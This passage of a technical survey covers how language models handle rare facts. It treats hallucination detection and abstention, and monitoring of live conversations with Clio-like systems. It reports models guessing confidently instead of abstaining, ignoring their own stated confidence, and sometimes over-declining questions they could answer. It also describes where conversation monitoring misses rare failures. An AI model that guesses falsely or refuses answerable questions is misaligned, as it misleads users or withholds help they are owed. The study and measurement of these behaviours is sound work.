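Reasoning may help because it gives the model another chance to find something it has stored. When models designed for reasoning used it, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. The storage test may somewhat overcount stored facts, since a hundred words of the original article can help a model guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

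Testing models on rare facts from Wikipedia also favours the models, because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, instead began with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They looked for facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and asked 32 models 1,094 questions about such facts, without letting them use search.

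The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, gave one of the two to another 45.3%, and failed on only 2.4%. In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% with two billion parameters to 8.5% with 397 billion. But Mallen and colleagues had found almost no benefit from size on their rarest questions.

A model that gives only one date may have stored both but treated the second as a mistake, especially since the question asks for a "birth date" in the singular. Reasoning raised the share of questions for which GPT-5.6 Sol gave both answers by 14 percentage points, so it had stored at least some of the answers it left out without reasoning. Models also gave both answers more often when more documents supported the less common one, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding about document counts. A user who sees only one date cannot tell from the answer that sources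 disagree.

Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent public sources, such as Wikipedia, confirmed both answers. This makes the scoring reliable but excludes facts that appear on a single obscure page. The test results suggest that such facts would be harder for the models. On average, the models gave both answers for 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, 12.0% of those about government and civic affairs, and 6.2% of those about consumer products.

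### Search has its own long tail

Search programs can also have trouble with rare names. An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Newer methods convert questions and passages to vectors and look for similar meanings. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on PopQA. The table shows how often the first ten passages contained the answer.

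| Search program | Rarest subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed, a larger vector model | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| RPDR, Zhang and colleagues' version of Contriever | 74.5% | 81.3% |

Vector search works well when the question and the passage are worded differently, but it can confuse similar names. For example, John X and John XIX may get nearly the same vector, whereas BM25 treats "X" and "XIX" as different words.

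Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by training Contriever on generated questions about rare subjects. They kept only the questions that another model could reconstruct from their vectors, expecting these to be easier to learn. Training on a random selection of the generated questions raised the score for rare subjects from 52.3% to 66.8%, about two-thirds of the full method's improvement. The rest came from the selection method. The training questions came from the same database as PopQA and used a similar format, so the gain may be smaller for questions that people write.

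Even the best program missed the answer for a quarter of the rarest subjects. But these programs searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A current assistant with web access can try several searches and read many pages, so it may find more answers. It will also find more pages that contradict one another, like those in Pan and colleagues' test.

### Why rare facts have to be memorised

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model has to memorise individual examples to do well on data with a long tail. Machine learning courses often warn against such memorisation, because the model may learn errors and coincidences instead of general patterns.

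He measured memorisation by comparing a model trained on the full data with one trained on everything except a single example:

memorisation = P(right on the example, trained with it) − P(right on the example, trained without it).

If a model gives a poet's birthplace correctly 90% of the time when one particular page is in the training data and 5% of the time when it isn't, the score is 0.85. Feldman suggests treating an example as memorised when the score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5.

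In any large set of examples, some kinds of input appear only once. Some of these are common enough to appear again in use, and others are so rare that they probably never will. A single example doesn't show which group it belongs to, so a model has to memorise both groups to benefit from the first.

Feldman calculated the cost of not doing so for 50,000 kinds of input that follow Zipf's law. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only example of their kind. On average, each of these kinds makes up 0.47/50,000 of future inputs. The 0.47 is a reduced count like the 0.73 that Good's method gives for words that occurred once in his newspaper sample. If there are ten equally likely labels and the model guesses instead of memorising, it will be wrong on 90% of these inputs. The additional error is

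0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 7%.

The lowest possible error in this example is about 15%, so refusing to memorise raises it to about 22%.

The argument assumes that the rest of the data doesn't reveal the right label. That assumption holds for a poet's birthplace but less so for grammar, where a new sentence usually follows patterns from others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites experiments with images and language that support Feldman's theory, but notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

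A strong guarantee of differential privacy prevents a model from memorising individual examples. Feldman cites an image recognition test on which accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.7% when researchers trained the same model with differential privacy. His theory predicts that such losses will be greatest for rare groups.

### Why a well-calibrated model invents facts

Even a model that memorises all its training text will encounter facts that the text did not contain. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala prove that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts text well must then state falsehoods at a predictable rate.

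"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" uses sentences such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" as examples. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because many people write that, and the user knows what she ate and can ignore a wrong suggestion. But if a model writes the whole sentence by itself, the sentence is almost certainly false.

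The proof concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur. If such a model generates each statement in a group with probability z, those statements must also have an average probability of z in real text.

Suppose a model trains on a million posts. Each one truthfully describes what someone had for lunch, and 200,000 of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of new posts will describe lunches that are not in the training data. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to unfamiliar lunches, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. If there are a million false lunches for every true one, nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. About a fifth of the lunches the model describes will be invented, even though all the training posts were true.

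Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false statements is at least

n₁/n − M − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of training documents and n₁ is the number of facts that occur exactly once. M measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and e^(−s) is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones. For the million posts and a perfectly calibrated model, with 99% confidence, the last two terms are about 0.03 and 0.62 percentage points, so at least 19.3% of the lunches the model generates must be made up. With only 1,000 posts, the last term alone would be nearly 20 points, and the lower bound would be close to zero.

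The proof assumes that each document is true and contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, and that the model writes without a prompt. Its strongest assumption is that all unfamiliar statements look equally likely, both to be true and to appear in text. Real lunches are more predictable, because some people eat the same thing every day, and a model can learn this and make fewer errors.

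Kalai and Vempala also give a version of the bound that drops the assumption about how often statements appear in text. This version multiplies the third term by n, which makes it 300 in the lunch example, far too large for the bound to be informative. *Innovation* (2026) makes the same point about large training sets and derives further lower bounds.

The result doesn't cover facts that a model can work out, such as sums, and it doesn't imply that a model must make errors on facts that occur several times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so their theory doesn't explain why models often invent references. Limited memory may be one cause. BLOOM wrongly answered about three-quarters of Kandpal and colleagues' trivia questions that had ten matching documents, so in practice a fact may need to appear many times before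 a model learns it.

Abstaining lets a model avoid the bound because it makes the model less calibrated. Suppose the lunch model writes "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise have invented a lunch. It then writes this about 20% of the time, although people almost never write it in lunch posts. M rises to about 0.2, and the lower limit on false statements falls to zero. Developers can teach a model to abstain in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, though scoring rules that reward guessing discourage it. Badhe and colleagues warn that post-training can also make models decline obscure questions they could have answered.

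Retrieval avoids the problem by supplying the missing fact, but only if the search finds the right document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document in its input, since a program could check the reply against the document and reject it if the two disagreed.

### Rare tasks and private context

The newer results suggest the 2022 forecasts were too pessimistic. Kimi K3 has more than a trillion parameters, perhaps a millionth of the larger figure that Kandpal and colleagues projected, yet it gave at least one confirmed answer to nearly 98% of Pan and colleagues' questions. The two tests used different questions, and training methods have changed as well as model size. Still, for facts on Wikipedia or several other public pages, larger models, reasoning and search have probably closed much of the gap.

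A request can be rare without depending on a rare fact. Someone might ask an assistant to adapt a 1950s knitting pattern for thicker wool and a left-handed knitter, which may be a new combination even if each fact involved is well known. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help with such requests, because a model can combine them in ways that were not in its training data.

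Models can fail at unusual tasks even when given the relevant facts. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open-source models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant symptoms. They also cite tests in which models failed at reasoning problems in African American English that they could reliably solve in standard English. Search would not have helped with those problems, since they already included all the necessary information. The question set *CoLoTa* (2025) tests common-sense reasoning about little-known subjects, which earlier tests of rare facts had largely ignored.

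Other requests depend on private context. If a user asks, "Did my sister say which train she's taking?", the answer may be in a message on the user's phone, and training a larger model on public text would not supply it. The assistant can retrieve the message if the user grants access. If the sister mentioned the train in a phone call, the assistant can only ask or say that it doesn't have the answer.

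PopQA and the tests by Calderon and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues can't measure how common such requests are, because every question needs an answer that researchers can check in public sources. A model could score 100% on all three and still fail every request that depends on unpublished information. Usage logs may also undercount these requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people stop asking unusual questions after getting wrong answers, which leaves developers with fewer examples to learn from.

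## From 2023: detecting unreliable answers to open-ended requests

Smart Compose withholds an email suggestion when the model gives it a low probability. The same rule works badly for a chat assistant, because most answers can be phrased in many ways, and the more ways there are, the less probable each one tends to be. Since 2023, researchers have tried to detect unreliable answers by comparing several answers to the same question, examining the numbers inside the model, and asking the model how confident it is.

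### Why word probabilities mislead

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and a model gives a total probability of 95% to answers that mean Paris. If it divides this equally among 20 wordings, such as "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", each gets less than 5%. If the user asks where an obscure poet was born, the same model might choose at random among four cities and always reply with just the name, so each reply gets 25%. The guess then looks about five times as reliable as any one wording of the Paris answer if we judge by the probability of the text. Averaging over the words, as Smart Compose does, corrects for the length of an answer but not for the number of ways to phrase it.

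The probabilities of single words have a similar problem. *HalluEntity* (2025) tests detectors on 18,785 labelled names and other details in biographies by ChatGPT. It reports that some uncertainty scores are often high for names simply because names carry a lot of information. A true biography could mention any of several towns after "She later moved to", so even a correct town may look doubtful.

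### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning, to look for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a different one. Lorenz Kuhn, one of the team, had published a first version of the method with others in 2023.

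The program first asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A language model then checks which answers imply each other, given the question, and the program puts those in one group. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together. Finally, the program calculates the entropy of the groups,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers. If six answers name Florence, three Siena and one Pisa, the result is

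0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten with different meanings score ln 10, or 2.30. Without the grouping, ten differently worded sentences about Paris would also score 2.30.

This version counts the answers, so it works even when a company keeps its model's probabilities private. The main version also uses those probabilities and performs about equally well.

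Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. They withheld the background passages that came with some sets because the models made too few errors with them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, meaning that a wrong answer scored higher than a right one in 79% of random pairs. Entropy without grouping and a classifier trained on the model's internal state both scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The models are now several generations old, but the method worked about equally well at 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

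The test closest to the long tail used biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of the 150 factual claims in the biographies, 45 were wrong. For each claim, the program generated six questions, collected three new answers to each and compared them with the original claim. This separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly. However, once the program had rejected the most suspicious 20% of claims, one version of asking directly left slightly fewer errors among the rest. With so few people in the test, either result could change with a different sample.

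Grouping answers can also go wrong. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", the program treated them as different and raised a false alarm. For less common languages, the model that compares answers may be weak. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead converts answers to vectors with a multilingual program and groups those with a similarity above 0.75. This method may merge answers that differ only in a date or a rare name, much as vector search confuses John X with John XIX.

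The method also takes a lot of computation. Besides ten extra answers, it needs from 18 checks if all the answers agree to 90 if none do. In the test, a biography of average length needed about 130 extra answers. Yarin Gal, who worked on the method, told the University of Oxford that the extra computation is a small drawback where reliability matters. That is reasonable for a question about a drug dose, but a keyboard has to respond between taps. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation by collecting answers only until the estimate is good enough.

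### Errors that repeat

A model whose training text predates an election may name the previous prime minister in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then 0, the same as for a consistently correct answer. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. The method can also miss mistakes that are less consistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree on it in 35% of tests.

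Newer models make many such errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple consistency check on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the study's scores.

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
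|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut errors by about two-thirds for three of the models, and by a third for Claude, which already declined a third of the questions without it. More samples would catch some of the remaining errors, since a model that picks at random between two wrong answers will repeat itself half the time. Every model also gave fewer correct answers with the check.

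For rare facts, the method should work well when the model has no basis for an answer, because its guesses will vary, but badly when something in the question suggests a particular wrong answer. For example, the model may say in all ten samples that an Argentine poet with an Italian name was born in Italy.

### Probing the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses this vector, h, to estimate the chance that an answer is wrong:

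P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

The weights w and the constant b come from training on answers that people or programs have labelled right or wrong. A probe needs only one answer, so it adds almost no computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids these labels by training the probe to predict semantic entropy. Such a probe probably also misses repeated errors, since its training data marks them as certain.

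Probes can do extremely well on questions like those in their training data. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports probe AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for three small models on four benchmarks. Methods based on repeated sampling never exceeded 0.541, far below Farquhar and colleagues' 0.79 for semantic entropy. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference. One of them, FEVER, consists of ready-made claims, and sampling a model's own answers is a poor way to check a claim the model did not write.

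In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared hidden states for paired examples. A simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.952, and nearly all of the signal was the difference between the two classes' average vectors. When they removed the direction of that difference from the data, detection fell to chance.

The useful direction changes with the task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several tasks and found that most pairs of weight vectors were close to perpendicular. If two are perpendicular, moving a hidden state along one doesn't change the other probe's score. A probe worked on a new task only when its direction was similar to that of the new task's own probe. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) likewise found that both simple and complex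 detectors performed close to chance outside their training data, even on similar question-answering tasks.

These experiments changed the dataset or task, not the rarity of the facts, so they don't directly measure performance on rare requests. But labelled examples of such requests are scarce by definition, and a score of 0.95 on familiar questions is little reason to trust a probe on unfamiliar ones. Semantic entropy has an advantage here because it needs no training on labelled errors.

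Like out-of-scope detectors, probes become less useful when the errors they are meant to detect are rare. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests probes on the hidden states of a separate model that reads the answer, so developers can check a model whose own hidden states they cannot see. The probe's F1 score was 0.763 overall but about 0.40 for two models that erred in roughly 10% of answers. The rarity of errors alone could lower F1 this much, even if the probe worked equally well on those models. A detector that catches 76% of wrong answers and flags 24% of correct ones has an F1 of 0.76 if half of all answers are wrong, but 0.39 if a tenth are.

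### Asking the model how sure it is

The method that needs the least computation is to ask the model for a confidence percentage along with its answer. Researchers check these percentages by grouping answers with similar stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaging the gaps. If a model gives 90% confidence for 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 30 points. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports an average gap of 32 points for a model that answers using retrieved documents, and many of its wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%.

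Training may contribute to this overconfidence. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), rewarding a model only for correct answers often makes its confidence less accurate, because a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer. The proposed remedy combines this reward with a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a model is right 60% of the time on a type of question, its average penalty is 0.24 when it claims 60% confidence and 0.33 when it claims 90%. The average penalty is lowest when the model reports its true accuracy.

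A model may not act on its confidence estimate, even when the estimate is useful. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would gain one point for a right answer, lose points for a wrong one, and score zero for abstaining. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 99% confident, but the models abstained hardly more often as the penalty rose.

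Wang and colleagues then had a program decide when to answer, using the model's stated confidence and the known penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved every model's average score at high penalties. All ten scores were still below zero, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often express their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. The results on these hard questions support the second claim better than the first. GPT-5-mini, for example, had an average calibration gap of 58 points.

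Models can be much better at rejecting unfamiliar names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names and allowed them to reply "NA". The models invented an answer 33.6% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for the worst model. In Wang and colleagues' test on hard questions, GPT-5-nano made the choice implied by its stated confidence only 19% of the time when penalties were high. A strange name may be easier to recognise than a hard question made of familiar words. But a model that replied "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on invented names, and a useful assistant also has to answer questions about real microbes that few people have studied.

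### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

All these methods produce a score, and developers still have to decide how high it must be before the assistant answers. Conformal abstention sets this threshold using a calibration set of questions with known answers. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the version in which the assistant abstains whenever its confidence score is below a threshold λ.

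Suppose developers want at most 5% of questions to get a wrong answer, and they have 999 calibration questions. They choose the lowest λ for which the assistant gives no more than 49 wrong answers, with any higher λ giving no more than that. In general, for n questions and a limit α, the rule is

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 covers the case where the next question also gets a wrong answer. That would make 50 in 1,000, and if the next question comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of the 50.

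In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) found that their abstention method reliably kept errors within the limit on several question sets. On a set with long answers, it abstained much less than methods that use the probability of the text. On short trivia answers, it performed about as well as those methods, as one would expect if text probabilities are misleading because phrasing varies.

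The 5% limit applies to all questions, including those the assistant declines. If it answers only 20% of them, a quarter of its answers could be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a guarantee about the accuracy of the answers the assistant gives. With this method, the average accuracy of those answers across six datasets was 75.0%, the highest of the methods compared.

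The guarantee also applies to the average error rate across common and rare questions. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers to 4% of common questions and 40% of rare ones, and rare ones make up 2% of the calibration set. The overall rate is 4.7%, within the limit. If rare questions grow to 20% of use, the rate rises to 11.2% with the same model and threshold. The guarantee fails because the mix of questions no longer matches the calibration set. It can also fail when the questions stay the same but the correct answers change, as after an election.

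Developers who can recognise rare questions could set a separate threshold for them. A 5% limit needs at least 19 calibration examples. With only 19, the threshold must be high enough that the assistant gets none of them wrong, so it would probably decline most rare questions.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame models' guessing on the tests that developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of ten popular benchmarks they surveyed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

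They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at one point, but the 2026 version uses 3.) A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

points for answering. At 80% confidence, it gains 0.2 points on average. At 60%, it loses 0.6, so it should abstain.

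The consistency check in the table reduced errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. When Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the question, versions with the check scored higher at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

This is good evidence that scoring can change which method looks best, but weaker evidence that benchmarks are why models guess. Accuracy was evidently not OpenAI's only concern, since it released GPT-5-mini even though the model was slightly less accurate on these questions than the earlier o4-mini, which answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

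There are also practical objections. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and the right penalty for an error depends on the harm it would cause. A single penalty treats a birthday that is off by one day the same as one that is off by decades. Rewarding abstention too much can make a model decline to answer indiscriminately, and *CalibraRL* found that models sometimes replied "I don't know" to questions they answered correctly on other attempts.

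It is also unclear how well models follow a stated rule. The four models in the 2026 study abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' test, which may be because that test used harder questions and included several smaller models. Even so, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the consistency check. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes training models to follow such rules, after an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds.

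*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. But penalizing wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. A model that is wrongly 95% confident that last year's prime minister is still in office should answer even under a penalty of 3.

### When to ask the user

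Some questions have no single right answer until the user gives more context. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their theory leaves out such cases because nobody can recognise the error from the question and answer alone.

A clarifying question is useful when the user has the missing information and the assistant could answer well with it. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and the assistant is right 90% of the time once it knows which one applies. A right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. Guessing the meaning gives a 45% chance of a right answer and averages −1.2 points. Asking averages 0.6, minus a penalty for the inconvenience to the user. If one meaning is 95% likely, guessing averages about 0.42, so asking is worthwhile only if that penalty is less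 than 0.18. Asking doesn't help with a request for an obscure poet's birthplace, because the user doesn't know it either.

Semantic entropy can be high both when a question is ambiguous and when the model doesn't know the answer. A model asked for the population of Cambridge may alternate between the cities in England and Massachusetts, while a model asked about a tiny village may give several invented numbers. A developer could tell these cases apart by adding a possible meaning to the question and sampling again. If the answers now agree, the assistant should ask the user which city they meant, and if they still vary, it should search or abstain. But a model that always assumes the English Cambridge has an entropy of zero, so a user in Boston may get the wrong population without warning.

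Assistants don't reliably ask for clarification when they should. In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, and none asked where the user had seen it, although ChatGPT mentioned that the meaning depends on context. One question can't show how often assistants fail to ask. Benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong don't help, since they give no credit for requesting clarification. Sometimes a system can find the missing context without asking, as when Amazon's search completion used shoppers' earlier searches.

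Asking too often takes up users' time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and an assistant asks a clarifying question for 80 of them and for 180 clear requests. If it would have guessed the right meaning for half of those 80, the 260 questions prevent 40 errors. At ten seconds per question, users spend 65 seconds for each error prevented. That may be worthwhile for booking a train but not for playing a song. The figure also assumes that users keep answering instead of giving up.

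The assistant can often avoid the delay of asking by covering both meanings in one reply, such as by giving the populations of both cities. A keyboard similarly shows three words instead of one. This works when there are few likely meanings and a wrong one does no harm. An assistant about to send money to one of two contacts named Alex has to ask which one.

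## From 2024: finding failures in live conversations

An assistant can abstain or ask a clarifying question when it detects its own uncertainty, but developers also need to find the failures it doesn't detect. Tests run before release miss many of these because they include only what the test writers thought of, while people ask chat assistants for help with tasks as varied as debugging code, planning weddings and designing experiments. Live conversations contain the failures that tests miss, but many of these conversations are private, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Since 2024, developers have used language models to read conversations and report only patterns that many users share.

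### Grouping conversations by topic

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this for its chat assistant, Claude. Clio starts with a random sample, in one case a million conversations from October 2024. A small language model then answers questions about each conversation. For example, it is told to describe what the user wanted overall in at most two sentences, leaving out all names. It also identifies the conversation's language and rates how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5.

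Clio then converts each summary of a user's request into a vector of 768 numbers and groups the vectors using k-means. An engineer chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

A larger model reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description that fit the group but not the other summaries. Clio sorts the thousands of groups into a few dozen broad categories and shows them on a map. Analysts can colour the map by, for example, the share of requests that Claude refused, so they may notice a problem on a topic that nobody had thought to test.

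To protect privacy, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Another model then removes descriptions that seem to contain private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic used Clio to find errors in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share that the classifiers flagged with the average concern score. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison found these errors without anyone having to guess in advance where they would be. However, it can't reveal errors that the classifiers and the concern scores share.

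### How accurate the groups are

In a study by Tamkin and colleagues, reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. These omissions could hide rare failures, since an unusual question in the middle of a long conversation may never reach the grouping step. Reviewers also checked 5,904 group assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

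To test the whole process, the researchers used Claude to write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It assigned 84% correctly in a similar set about harmful topics. An automated privacy auditor found private information in about 10% of a sample of real conversations, in 1.5% of their summaries, and in none of the final group descriptions.

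These results support Clio's description of common uses. They are much weaker evidence about rare uses, because each of the 20 topics had nearly 1,000 artificial conversations. The test can't show whether Clio would find a topic that came up only ten times.

### What a minimum group size hides

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Suppose Clio keeps only groups of at least 50 conversations (an invented number), and a failure affects one conversation in 100,000. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten examples, and Clio would discard them even if it put all ten in their own group. A sample of ten million would contain about 100 examples and cost about $4,900 to process, so a larger sample may be enough to find failures this rare. It would not help if all 100 came from one person, because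 Clio also requires each group to include a minimum number of accounts.

The ten examples may not form their own group. K-means assigns every conversation to some group, so the ten could end up with 140 ordinary ones. The description would then cover only what most of the 150 had in common. Many failures also have no topic in common. If Claude gives the wrong birthplace for a poet, the summary of the user's request is the same as if the answer had been right. To find such errors, Clio would have to group conversations by something about the reply, such as whether the user disputed it.

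For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the removal of private descriptions. A few authorised employees can then trace a group to the accounts behind it. The company could look for rare quality problems the same way, but more employees would then have access to private conversations.

Minimum sizes don't fully protect privacy either. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) points out that without further safeguards, a single conversation can strongly influence a group's description. Google's researchers therefore built Urania, which *SHIP* (2026) describes as a version of Clio with differential privacy, the formal limit on how much one contribution can affect a result. Urania adds noise to the positions of the centres, the number of conversations in each group and the counts of keywords used to describe the groups. It skips groups whose noisy count is below a threshold.

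Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested URANIA on public chatbot conversations and compared its results with those of a simplified Clio. Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy.

| ε for placing the centres | Groups | Topics also found without privacy protection | Comparisons in which a model preferred the private description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 3,700 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | about 3,300 | 46% | 65% |
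| 4 | – | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | about 300 | 8% | 64% |

Reducing ε from 10 to 8 removed 11% of the groups but 36% of the topics that had remained. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but their tests could not show which.

The last column does not show that most topics had disappeared, because a language model judged the descriptions one conversation at a time. It received each conversation with its two descriptions, and it chose the private description about as often at the strictest setting as at the loosest.

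*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vectors with keywords. A language model lists a few keywords for each conversation, and the program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps only keywords whose noisy counts are above a threshold. The language model uses these keywords to propose a list of topics and sorts the conversations into them. It then repeats the process within each topic.

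With stronger privacy, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader, but they still make sense. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The list then has the same weakness as a fixed test, because it contains only what the model could have produced without seeing any conversations. Calliope's descriptions matched the conversations better than Urania's, but processing a dataset of a million short requests cost about $175 with Calliope and $40 with Urania.

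Neither system follows a continuous stream of conversations. Cohen and colleagues write that distinguishing a new trend from noise as conversations arrive remains an open problem. A news event or a new product can make a request common within a day, so the delay before the next analysis may matter as much as the threshold.

### Counting without reading

Anthropic's servers hold the conversations that Clio analyses. Other AI features work on private data stored on a phone, which their developer may not be allowed to see. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google gathers statistics on such features. Phones upload encrypted data to sealed processors like the ones that count new words for Gboard.

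There, a language model with four billion parameters sorts each upload into a category according to the developer's instructions. The system resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next. Another program counts the uploads in each category and adds noise to the totals, and only those totals leave the processor. The developers of Google's Recorder app used this system to learn how common various topics were in users' transcripts.

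With Clio, a few authorised employees can go back to the original conversations, but nobody can with Google's system, so errors in its labels are harder to notice. Suppose a developer uses the model to count garbled transcripts, and one transcript in 1,000 is garbled. If the model labels all of these correctly but also labels 1% of the good ones as garbled, the developer sees a rate of about 1.1% instead of the true 0.1%, and about 91% of the transcripts labelled garbled are good. The developer could correct for this by measuring the model's error rate on volunteers' transcripts, if those resemble other users' transcripts.

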